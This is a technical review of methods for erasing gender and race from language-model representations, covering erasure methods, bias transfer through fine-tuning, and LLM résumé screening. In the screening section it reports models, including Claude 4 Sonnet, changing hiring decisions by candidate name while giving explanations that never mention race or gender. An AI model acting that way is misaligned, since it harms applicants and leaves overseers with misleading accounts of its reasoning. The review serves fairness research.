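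Each round of Obliviator has two steps. In the first, a small neural network learns to turn the current vectors xᵢ into new vectors z that minimise

HSIC(z, concept) − τ₁ · HSIC(z, x) − τ₂ · HSIC(z, xᵢ) − τ₃ · HSIC(z, label)

Here x is the encoder's original vector, and the weights τ determine how much each kind of information counts. The last term requires task labels, so users without them leave it out.

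The second step selects functions of z that have no covariance with the concept and as much covariance as possible with x, xᵢ and the label. Their values become the input to the next round. HSIC sums many separate signals, so the network can lower its loss by dropping weak ones that matter for the task. The second step strengthens those signals before the next round removes more of the concept. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without this step, gender and profession accuracy both fell at first, then levelled off before gender accuracy reached chance.

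### Correlation between concept and label

The tweets give the clearest measurements of how much accuracy is lost when dialect and sentiment are correlated, because researchers can set the strength of the correlation. Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator to DeepMoji's vectors without using sentiment labels. In the row marked 80%, African-American English accounts for 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The columns show sentiment accuracy and the RMS TPR gap between dialects, in points, for the original vectors and after erasure reduced the race probe's accuracy to 65% and 55%.

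| Skew | Accuracy: original | Race at 65% | Race at 55% | Gap: original | Race at 65% | Race at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 13.6 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 60% | 75.6 | 72.9 | 69.6 | 24.1 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 68.8 | 62.8 | 32.1 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| 80% | 72.4 | 64.1 | 57.8 | 38.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Reducing the race probe's accuracy to 55% lowers the classifier's accuracy by less than one point in the balanced data and by 14.6 points in the most skewed data.

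The meaning of this loss depends on whether the test tweets had the same skew as the training tweets, and the reported results show that they did not. If they had, dialect would be a useful clue, and accuracy before erasure should rise with the skew, as it did in the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues. Here it falls. The parity gap is stronger evidence. At the 80% level it was 37.5 points before erasure, almost the same as the TPR gap. If happy tweets had been 60 points more common in one dialect than in the other, that difference alone would have added roughly 25 points to the parity gap. Happy tweets must therefore be about equally common in both dialects in the test data.

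On balanced tests, erasure raised accuracy with CausaLM and, in Shen and colleagues' comparison, with INLP and adversarial training. Obliviator's accuracy fell, probably because it determines what to erase from the skewed tweets. In those tweets, sentiment is itself a clue to dialect. If a sentiment classifier is right with probability a in both dialects, then guessing "African-American English" for every tweet it labels happy, and the other dialect for the rest, is right with probability

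0.8 · a + 0.2 · (1 − a)

To keep this below 55%, a must be below about 58%, and Obliviator's classifier ended up at 57.8%. The close match may be partly luck, since Akbari and colleagues probably tested their race probes on the balanced tweets, where this limit does not apply. But the loss grows with the skew because an erasure that hides dialect in skewed data must also remove much of the sentiment information, which is still missing when the classifier is used on data without the correlation.

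In Shen and colleagues' experiment, INLP and adversarial training avoided this partly because they erased much less. Adversarial training also learned from the sentiment labels while erasing the concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried to preserve sentiment accuracy by training each round's probe on texts from a single, randomly chosen sentiment class, so that the probe could not use sentiment to predict dialect. INLP still lowered accuracy more as the skew increased. Accuracy fell from 76% to 75% in the balanced data and from 84% to 67% at the 80% level, where INLP reduced the TPR gap from 45 to 15 points. Their test tweets seem to have had the same skew as the training tweets, so part of the 17-point loss comes from removing dialect information that helped predict sentiment.

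### The last traces of the concept

In most of Obliviator's experiments on tweets, lowering race accuracy from 65% to 55% was not worth the loss in sentiment accuracy. At the 80% level, it lowered sentiment accuracy by another 6.2 points and left the TPR gap at 9.2 points, while the parity gap rose from 2.0 to 6.7 points. At the 60% level, sentiment accuracy fell by 3.3 points and the TPR gap grew by one point. The TPR gap shrank noticeably only at the 70% level.

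The following true positive rates assume that the test data are balanced and that the gap is the same size for happy and sad tweets. At the 80% level, the original classifier correctly classified about 53% of the tweets in the two combinations of sentiment and dialect where it did worst, and 91% in the other two. Stopping erasure early, with the race probe at 65%, raised the lower rate to about 59% but reduced the higher one to 69%. Nearly complete erasure, with the probe at 55%, left the lower rate at 53% and reduced the higher one to 62%.

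Erasure also became more expensive towards the end on the biographies. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, compared INLP with their own method, FaRM, on BERT's vectors, without using profession labels:

| Method | Profession accuracy | Nonlinear gender probe | RMS TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 80.9% | 99.6% | 17.1 |
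| INLP | 77.8% | 94.9% | 9.6 |
| FaRM | 55.8% | 55.6% | 7.9 |

INLP reduced the gap by 7.5 points and accuracy by 3.1 points. FaRM hid gender far better, but it reduced the gap by only 1.7 points more than INLP did, and accuracy by 22 points more. FaRM reduced the gap more with simple word vectors from FastText, from 18.5 to 0.6 points, but its profession accuracy was only 54.8%, compared with 76.3% for INLP on the same vectors.

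Obliviator reduced the gap on BERT's biographies from 15.7 to 4.6 points, one of the largest reductions reported for these vectors. Akbari and colleagues' table of gaps does not include the matching profession accuracies. The nearest figures come from Simai and colleagues' own test of Obliviator on BERT's vectors. When a gender probe was about 56% accurate, profession accuracy was about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. If the 4.6-point gap comes from a similar stage of erasure, profession accuracy fell by around 20 points.

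The correlation between gender and profession in these biographies cannot by itself explain a fall in accuracy from 80% to 56%. By the same reasoning as in Zhao and Gordon's bound, the correlation limits a classifier with exact demographic parity to an accuracy of roughly 85% to 90%, which is more than BERT's unaltered vectors achieve.

### A cheaper way to keep the rest

Results from Simai and colleagues' October 2026 method support this conclusion. Without using profession labels, the method kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy at about 56%. That profession accuracy is 18 points higher than Obliviator's without those labels and 13 points higher than Obliviator's with them.

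Both methods remove the concept by minimising HSIC, and differ mainly in how they preserve the other information in the vector. Simai and colleagues train a decoder to rebuild the original vector from the erased vector and the concept label. Giving HSIC more weight in the loss erases more of the concept, and they obtained their trade-off curve by training a separate model for each of several weights.

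Obliviator instead tries to keep HSIC between the old and new vectors high, which Simai and colleagues argue is a poor substitute for keeping information. For example, multiplying every vector by 0.01 loses no information, because multiplying by 100 restores the originals. But it brings the vectors so close together that a fixed measure of similarity hardly distinguishes them, and HSIC falls almost to zero. Obliviator normalises its vectors, which prevents this failure, but it can still favour information that its similarity measure picks up over information that matters for the task.

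A simulation in the same paper isolates the unavoidable part of the loss. Simai and colleagues generated data from three random numbers and a concept with four values, and varied how strongly the concept depended on the first number. After erasure, a probe did no better than chance at predicting the concept at every strength of dependence. The second and third numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable throughout. The first became gradually harder to recover as its link to the concept grew stronger, but most of it survived at moderate strengths. So a good method loses roughly the information that overlaps with the concept.

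The advantage on real texts may be somewhat smaller than it appears in the curves. For every method, Simai and colleagues plot the best of five training runs, whereas Akbari and colleagues plotted their worst. The 18-point difference is unlikely to come from this choice alone, but it is a difference in accuracy at equal leakage, and the results on tweets showed that leakage and the TPR gap can diverge in this range.

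### What task labels change

A method that knows which information the task needs can protect it directly. FaRM exists in one version with task labels and one without, and the two show the difference well. Both versions measure how widely a set of vectors is spread, using the number of bits needed to store each vector with precision ε:

R(Z) = ½ · log₂ det( I + (d / nε²) · ZᵀZ )

Z contains n vectors of d numbers each. Widely scattered vectors need more bits than vectors that lie close together.

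When FaRM has no task labels, it trains a network to spread out the vectors as much as possible, both within each gender and overall. Vectors of the same gender then have little in common that a probe could use. But the training objective doesn't include professions, so the vectors of two surgeons may lose their similarity too.

With task labels, FaRM trains BERT and a classifier together to minimise

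L_task + λ · [ R(all texts) − average R(each group) ]

The bracket is zero when the vectors of both groups are spread out equally in every direction, which pushes the groups to overlap. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi could not use this term without labels, because without them the network squeezed all the vectors together and lost most of the information.

The next table compares FaRM with BERT trained in the ordinary way on each task. Leakage is the probe's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) minus the score from always guessing the larger group. PAN16 is another collection of tweets, and the "mention" task is to detect whether a tweet mentions another user.

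| Task | Hidden concept | Task F1: BERT | FaRM | Leakage: BERT | FaRM | TPR gap: BERT | FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (DIAL) | Race | 76.9 | 73.2 | 18.4 | 0.2 | 14 | 14 |
| Mention (DIAL) | Race | 81.7 | 78.8 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mention (PAN16) | Gender | 89.7 | 88.7 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Mention (PAN16) | Age | 89.3 | 88.6 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Hiding the concept lowered accuracy by at most 3.7 points, but the TPR gap did not shrink in any of the four cases. The gap was already small in three cases, but on sentiment the 14-point gap between the dialects remained after the probe could no longer predict race.

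Leakage was probably higher than the table shows. Akbari and colleagues tested fine-tuned vectors with their stronger probes. After the best older methods, including FaRM, the probes' accuracy was still 12 to 14 points above chance.

The paper's result for biographies with task labels is hard to believe. Profession F1 was 99.9 before and after erasure, while other researchers' classifiers are right 80% to 87% of the time. Something in that experiment probably revealed the profession to the classifier, so we can learn little from it about how much erasure reduces accuracy.

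Task labels help most when information about the task makes up a small part of what the vectors contain. With labels, Obliviator removed race from the mention tweets with little loss of accuracy, even though BERT was frozen. Labels made less difference on the biographies. Akbari and colleagues suggest this is because distinguishing 28 professions draws on much of the information in a vector, so an erasure designed to keep the vector intact already protects many of the distinctions. The information needed for a yes-or-no label, such as whether a tweet mentions a user, is easier to lose.

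### SPLICE: preserving the covariance with the label

Linear erasure can use task labels too. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) introduces SPLICE, later renamed SPLINCE, which adds a second condition to LEACE. If P is the matrix that transforms the vectors, z the concept and y the task label, the two conditions are

P · Cov(x, z) = 0 and P · Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

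The first gives linear guardedness, and the second leaves the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. SPLICE relies on the assumption that this covariance shows where the task-relevant information is.

Suppose there are 10 female surgeons, 40 male surgeons, 40 female nurses and 10 male nurses. The first number in each vector is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses.

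| | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeons | (1, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (−1.5, 2.5) |
| Male surgeons | (−1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (−0.375, 0.625) |
| Female nurses | (1, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (0.375, −0.625) |
| Male nurses | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.6) | (1.5, −2.5) |

After either method, women and men have the same average vector. LEACE reduces the average difference between surgeons and nurses in the second number from 2 to 1.28, and SPLICE restores it to 2. With SPLICE, a last layer left unchanged after the erasure therefore receives a signal of the size it was trained on. This can matter a lot when the concept and the label are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, LEACE kept only 0.07 of the covariance with the task label, and SAL kept only 0.001.

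But SPLICE hasn't recovered any lost information. Each SPLICE vector in the table is LEACE's second number multiplied by (−0.9375, 1.5625), so a new linear layer could undo the change. The paper proves more generally that SPLICE, LEACE and SAL all lead to the same predictions if the last layer is retrained without a penalty on large weights. SPLICE can help only if the last layer is frozen or retrained with such a penalty.

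On the full set of biographies, with a retrained last layer, SPLICE left accuracy unchanged but lowered the TPR gap only slightly, from 14.2 to 13.3 points.

The second condition may also preserve bias by design, because SPLICE keeps all covariance with the label, including any that exists only because of gender. In the example, the first number began as a pure marker of gender and covaried with profession only because most nurses were women. SPLICE keeps that covariance, so a frozen classifier that used the marker will go on using it. Female and male surgeons also remain easy to tell apart, with second numbers of 2.5 and 0.625, a larger difference than after LEACE. If past recruiters labelled the data unfairly, the covariance that SPLICE keeps also includes the effect of their judgements.

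### Better encoders

Akbari and colleagues argue that erasure lowers profession accuracy less when the encoder comes from a more capable language model, because such models keep gender and profession more separate. They compared four encoders on the biographies without further training. GPT-2 is about as capable as BERT and had almost the same trade-off curve. Llama-3.2-1B had a better one. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B and profession labels, profession accuracy fell only mildly even as gender accuracy approached chance. They conclude that the loss of accuracy reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real link between gender and profession.

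Simai and colleagues got more mixed results with the same encoders. These accuracies are approximate, and the levels of gender leakage are similar but not identical. The lower figure for Obliviator is presumably for the version without profession labels.

| Encoder | Gender probe | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues' method | Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
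| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

With the paper's own method, DeepSeek was only two points better than BERT. Llama's higher accuracy comes with more leakage, so it is not directly comparable. Obliviator did better with DeepSeek than with BERT at the upper end of its range, but worse at the lower end. The larger models also produce longer vectors (2,048 and 4,096 numbers, compared with 768 for BERT and GPT-2), and the extra length may help as much as a cleaner separation of concepts.

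A better encoder does not always leave a smaller gap. On the biographies, Obliviator reduced the TPR gap from 15.2 to 6.6 points with DeepSeek and from 15.7 to 4.6 points with BERT. On the sentiment tweets, however, DeepSeek was more accurate than BERT at every level of the gap.

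## Whether removal before fine-tuning reaches the final classifier

Most of the experiments so far kept the encoder frozen and trained only a classifier on its vectors. Many organisations also fine-tune the encoder, which changes its weights during task training. If a method erases gender from a general language model before that step, as CausaLM does, fine-tuning may bring it back.

Fine-tuning can restore the erased gender information because erasure changes the encoder but leaves words such as "she", "husband" and "mother" in the biographies. If gender helps to predict profession in the training data, an encoder that detects gender can reach a lower loss, so training tends to restore that ability. With balanced training data, detecting gender does little to lower the loss.

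Erasure after fine-tuning does not have this problem, because the encoder no longer changes and training cannot give the last layer information that the erased vector g(h(x)) lacks. The last layer can still learn to use whatever the erasure missed, which is why the TPR gap grew again when Belrose and colleagues retrained that layer after LEACE.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. The hypothesis holds that the stereotypes a language model learns in pre-training carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning. If it is true, removing stereotypes from one general model could make many later classifiers fairer. They fine-tuned the 2019 model RoBERTa to predict professions from biographies without pronouns and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

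Before fine-tuning, they measured how much more strongly RoBERTa associated each occupation with "she" than with "he". They then reduced this bias with SentDebias, which finds the main gender directions v₁, …, v_k and subtracts them from the word vectors:

ĥ = h − γ · Σⱼ (h·vⱼ) · vⱼ

This is an ordinary projection when γ = 1, but Steed and colleagues also tried much larger values. The association between occupations and pronouns weakened as intended, but the fine-tuned classifiers hardly changed. Their chance of recognising a surgeon was still 1.3 times as high for men as for women. Even with γ = 50, the gender gaps across professions had a correlation of 0.96 with the gaps without debiasing.

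This is a fairly weak test of erasure, because SentDebias edits word vectors and not the encoder's final representation. In a more informative experiment, Steed and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's weights with random numbers, erasing anything it had learned about gender, and then trained it on the biographies. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the gaps followed almost the same pattern across professions, with a correlation of 0.93. An encoder can therefore learn the bias from the biographies alone, and even perfect erasure beforehand would not prevent that.

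A regression across all the models supported the same conclusion. For biographies, a 10% increase in the share of women in a profession corresponded to a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Reducing the general model's bias by as much as SentDebias did for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. The general model mattered more in the toxicity task than for biographies. A large increase in its negative associations with a group corresponded to 3.7% more false alarms about comments mentioning that group, while a 10% increase in the share of toxic mentions in the training data corresponded to 6.3% more.

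### Mitigation that partly survived

In an earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing bias. They then discarded the classifier, kept the encoder, and fine-tuned it on new data without trying to reduce bias again.

For biographies, the first stage used an adversary trained to predict gender. For hate speech, it penalised the classifier for relying on words such as "muslim", which can cause harmless sentences to be flagged as hate speech. The table compares this approach with ordinary fine-tuning, with a first stage without bias reduction, and with reducing bias directly in the final task. Gab is a social network and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum. Lower numbers mean less bias.

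| First dataset → final dataset | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | First stage without mitigation | First stage with mitigation | Mitigation in the final task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies → other biographies | TPR gap | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Gab → other Gab posts | False-alarm gap | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | False-alarm gap | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | False-alarm gap | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

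Some of the benefit survived the second round of training, but much of it came from the additional training data. On the biographies, two-stage training lowered the gap by 1.8 points with mitigation and by 1.2 points without it. The 0.6-point difference is about as large as the variation between runs. The effect was much clearer for hate speech when both stages used posts from Gab.

After testing on biographies, Jin and colleagues tested on coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The model was more biased after two-stage training (a performance difference of 9.3 points) than after ordinary fine-tuning (8.0), but it was even more biased when the first stage included no mitigation (10.5).

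Jin and colleagues and Steed and colleagues both found that cleaning the model before fine-tuning had little effect on the gap in biographies, so they disagree less about this task than their conclusions suggest. They also used different interventions. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole encoder on a related task, whereas SentDebias only subtracts a few directions from word vectors. Steed and colleagues see the two results as compatible, because further fine-tuning can overwrite some of what a model learned in pre-training.

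Freezing the encoder in the second stage, which should preserve the mitigation, did not reliably make the classifier fairer. It lowered the false-alarm gap from 12.2 to 7.8 when the final dataset was Gab, but raised it from 6.9 to 8.2 when it was Stormfront. In a similar experiment on African-American English, the share of harmless tweets that the classifier did not flag fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that freezing the encoder limits what the classifier can learn, so it relies on simple but misleading clues.

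### Changing the task data

If the classifier learns its bias from the task data, changing those data might reduce it. Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each profession had equal numbers of women and men, and reported that the gaps stayed much the same. Han and colleagues, who kept their encoder frozen, had found that balancing reduced the gap by more than a third.

The disagreement may come partly from the measure. Steed and colleagues support their conclusion with a correlation of 0.94 between the professions' gaps with and without balancing. But the correlation would be just as high if balancing had halved every gap. The biographies they used also lacked pronouns, so balancing could not reduce the classifier's reliance on pronouns.

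In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) examined what such changes do to the encoder. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on several versions of the biographies, then froze the encoder and retrained only the last layer on the original, skewed data. If the bias returned, the encoder must still have contained the information needed for it.

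In the next table, gender extractability is a probe score that is higher when the probe can learn gender more easily. The middle columns give the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women, and the last two columns give the sum of the gaps in false positive rates.

| Training data | Gender extractability | Correlation: before retraining | After | False positive gaps: before | After |
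|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Balanced by discarding biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gender words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Discarding biographies made the predictions much less biased, but most of this improvement was in the last layer and disappeared when that layer was retrained on skewed data. In another test, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a last layer on balanced data, which lowered the correlation to 0.15. A company that publishes only the encoder of a fair classifier may therefore pass on little of the fairness.

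Orgad and colleagues argue that gender extractability can warn of this. Before they retrained the last layer, extractability explained only 5% of the variation in the summed TPR gaps, which fits Shen and colleagues' finding that leakage is a poor guide to those gaps. After retraining, it explained 45%. Extractability is therefore more useful for judging an encoder that someone else will build on than for judging a finished classifier. It is still a rough guide, since the encoder trained without gender words had less than half the extractability of the one trained on the smaller balanced set, yet both ended with a correlation of about 0.7.

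### Masking proxies for gender

Steed and colleagues found that deleting the names of groups from the toxicity data helped only when the model had no pre-training. A follow-up paper, *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022), suggests why deleting group words often fails. While learning to guess hidden words in pre-training, a language model learns which words tend to occur near "she", and those words can serve as proxies for "she".

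Panda and colleagues' method, D-Bias, also hides the proxies. For each word w and group word a, it computes

nPMI(w, a) = log[ p(w, a) / (p(w) · p(a)) ] / ( −log p(w, a) )

where p(w, a) is the probability that the two words occur together. The score is 1 if they always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and approaches −1 if they never do. D-Bias masks every word whose highest score is above a threshold, then fine-tunes BERT on the masked texts. These are the results on the biographies:

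| Method | Profession accuracy | RMS TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.0% | 14.5 |
| Masking gender words only | 85.9% | 10.3 |
| D-Bias | 84.4% | 8.8 |
| Masking 30% of words at random | 85.4% | 11.0 |
| INLP | 85.0% | 11.3 |
| RLACE | 85.1% | 11.7 |

Panda and colleagues applied INLP and RLACE after fine-tuning, so these rows show the effect of erasure at the last layer. Erasure reduced the gap by about three points. Masking words at random did slightly better, which suggests that part of the benefit of D-Bias comes from making the classifier depend less on any single word. The proxies mattered more for toxicity, where D-Bias reduced the average false positive rate across groups on template sentences from 7.3% to 1.8%, while masking only the group words gave a rate of 7.7%.

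### Bias in the model and bias in its predictions

The studies also measured the bias of a general model in different ways, and the choice affects whether it appears to carry over. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined the most common measure of the time, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each word w, such as "career" or "family", WEAT computes

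s(w) = average cos(w, male words) − average cos(w, female words)

where cos is the cosine similarity between two word vectors. It then compares the scores of two sets of words, such as words about careers and words about families.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues took word vectors from two older methods, word2vec and fastText, and increased or reduced their bias. They trained hundreds of models on these vectors for coreference resolution in English and for hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. They compared the vectors' WEAT scores with the models' gaps in precision and recall between groups. No correlation held across tasks and languages. In coreference resolution, they found a moderate positive correlation for word2vec vectors but none for fastText vectors. In some of the hate-speech experiments, the correlation was negative.

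Fine-tuning cannot explain this result, because the word vectors stayed frozen. The way bias was measured probably explains part of it. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from each task's test data. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference resolution but remained weak or absent for hate speech detection. Coreference resolution still showed a performance difference of about 0.1 when WEAT was zero.

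*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same sensitivity with a different measure. That measure had correlated strongly with bias in the predictions when researchers computed both on the same dataset, but the correlation nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025) when they computed the measure on a different dataset. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models fine-tuned on the biographies and found that some measures of the general model's bias correlated strongly with bias in the predictions, while others correlated much less. A lack of correlation may therefore mean that the two scores measured different things, not that fine-tuning erased the model's bias.

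In *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue that association bias, which concerns how a model represents words that refer to a group, may have no connection to unequal performance for the people in that group.

Their thought experiment has four groups, who live in the north, east, south and west. All of them post comments using the same three words, one positive, one neutral and one negative. Each group also uses the name of one other group as an insult. Southerners use "northern", northerners use "eastern", easterners use "western" and westerners use "southern". Each of a group's four words accounts for a quarter of its comments.

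A classifier trained on these comments learns that "northern" is negative. If a developer removes this association to reduce bias against northerners, the classifier may fail to recognise insults written by southerners, who are the only people to use the word. It will not get better at classifying northerners' comments, because they never contain the word.

Removing the association would help northerners if they used "northern" more often than others did, or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues doubt that people generally use words for their own group like this. They cite research showing, for instance, that Democrats on Twitter mention the Republican party more often than Republicans do. In the biographies, however, "she" usually refers to the woman whose profession the classifier predicts, so changing how a model treats the word can directly affect women. The thought experiment is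 more relevant to tweets and reviews, where people often write about others.

Cabello and colleagues also compared 13 language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They found no consistent relationship between three measures of association bias and how well the models predicted the words that women and men chose to fill a blank in a sentence. The smaller RoBERTa model was among the most biased by one measure but had the smallest difference between women and men by another. With only 13 models, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The models also had no task-specific fine-tuning, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning undoes erasure.

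### Larger language models

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extends the question to models that people adapt by writing a prompt. It used sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was male. It applied the same measure before and after adding a prompt, to avoid the mismatch in earlier studies.

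For Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models, the correlation across 40 occupations was at least 0.94. With Llama 3 8B, prompting reduced the average bias from 36.9% to 27.8% but left its pattern almost unchanged. The correlation also persisted with up to 100 worked examples in the prompt. The best prompt from earlier research reduced bias in Llama 3 8B to 5.7%, but the correlation remained at 0.93 or higher for Mistral and Falcon.

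So the claim that a general model's bias matters little does not extend to prompting. This makes sense because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and no task training overwrites what the model has learned. Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim causation, and they did not erase gender from any model. They also found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, kept the pattern of bias, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Fine-tuning therefore does not automatically replace a model's earlier associations. Unlike the biographies, instruction data may contain no strong link between gender and a particular label.

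A 2026 study of status and decisions still found that a model's associations do not reliably predict its decisions, as the title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) states. But measuring a correlation is different from changing the model and observing the result. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, did the latter with Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. They asked the models questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, and trained them to consider "women" and "men" equally likely answers. The loss was

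L = −λ₁ · L_stereotype + λ₂ · L_opposite + λ₃ · L_gap + λ₄ · L_change

The first two terms make the stereotypical answer less likely and the opposite answer more likely. The third penalises any difference between the two answers' probabilities, so that training does not reverse the stereotype. The fourth keeps the model's other behaviour close to the original.

Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models, both as frozen encoders and as fine-tuned classifiers, to make predictions from credit, employment and income data. They report fairer predictions in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. They chose the final versions by accuracy alone, so the improvement does not come from selecting the fairest ones. This is evidence that fine-tuning does not always cancel earlier debiasing.

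Arzaghi and colleagues' finding does not overturn Steed and colleagues' result for biographies. The new method balances a model's answers about women and men, whereas erasure is meant to keep gender information from the classifier. The data were also different: tables of personal details instead of long texts with many indirect clues. Predictions became even fairer when Arzaghi and colleagues added gender-swapped examples to the task data, so debiasing the general model had left some bias.

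## Tests close to deployment: language models that screen job applicants

An employer who uses a large language model to screen applicants does not have to train a classifier. The employer gives the model a résumé and a prompt asking whether to interview the person, and the model's "Yes" or "No" is the prediction. An erasure can run inside the finished model every time it processes a résumé, so no later fine-tuning can undo it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this kind of erasure on real résumés in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Their experiment is the erasure study closest to actual hiring, but it was still a simulation, and no employer acted on the answers.

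### Realistic prompts bring back the gaps

Karvonen and Marks used 111 résumés of IT workers. They made four versions of each, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. They measured bias as the difference in the share of "Yes" answers between two groups. The versions differ only in name and pronouns, so this difference is a counterfactual effect. Nobody had labelled which candidates deserved an interview, so the study does not report true positive rates or accuracy.

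Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on equal opportunity. Earlier studies had found that such instructions work, and they also worked here when the prompt was simple. The race gap, averaged over the four instructions, was at most two percentage points in each of four open models.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, the race gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 1.9 to 11.6 points, even though the prompt still contained the instructions against bias. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

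In every model where the added context produced a clear bias, the bias favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's page made little difference, and text from Palantir's careers page also produced gaps in the same direction.

Other studies have also found bias in favour of women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured gender gaps in 13 models. Only the oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men, by 1.9 points. Ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no measurable gap. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), which covers 29 models and 177 occupations, the models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. The study links both effects to changes that alignment training makes in the models' representations. Removing only race and gender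 from those representations would leave the penalty for disability in place.

Asking a model to explain its reasoning before answering did not reliably reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks report that it removed the bias with Meta's text, though GPT-4o's average race gap was still almost four points. When the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps returned in all three commercial models tested.

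A recruiter who read only the explanations would also not notice the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. For example, it accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her government experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

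### Affine concept editing

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing (ACE), which moves a model's activations to a neutral point between two groups. Activations are the vectors that the model computes at each layer to represent each token (a word or piece of a word).

The method first needs a direction for the concept. Karvonen and Marks took it from short decision scenarios that a language model had written for an earlier study, with the race or gender of the person varied. For each layer they computed the average activation r₊ for one group and r₋ for the other. They divided the difference between the averages by the standard deviation σ of each number in the activations, then scaled the result to length one:

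u = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε), scaled to length 1

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The neutral value b lies halfway between the two groups along this direction:

b = ½ · (r₊·u + r₋·u)

When the model reads a résumé, ACE gives every activation v this neutral value along u and leaves the perpendicular part alone:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) · u

If activations for one group averaged 6 along the direction and those for the other averaged 2, ACE would set every activation's value along that direction to 4. To neutralise race and gender together, Karvonen and Marks subtracted a correction for each at every token and every layer.

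A projection like INLP's would instead set the value to 0. That can be a problem if activations normally lie far from zero, because later layers then receive values unlike any in training. In preliminary tests, zeroing the directions worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Like LEACE, ACE uses the groups' averages, but the formula above does not guarantee that the averages become equal. Suppose the averages differ by 2 in each of two numbers, whose standard deviations are 1 and 2. Dividing the differences by the standard deviations gives a direction proportional to (2, 1). Removing the difference along that direction leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8), so a linear probe could still detect the group. Karvonen and Marks report no probe accuracies. They wanted to stop race and gender from influencing the decision, not to remove every trace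 of them from the model.

### Interview rates after the edit

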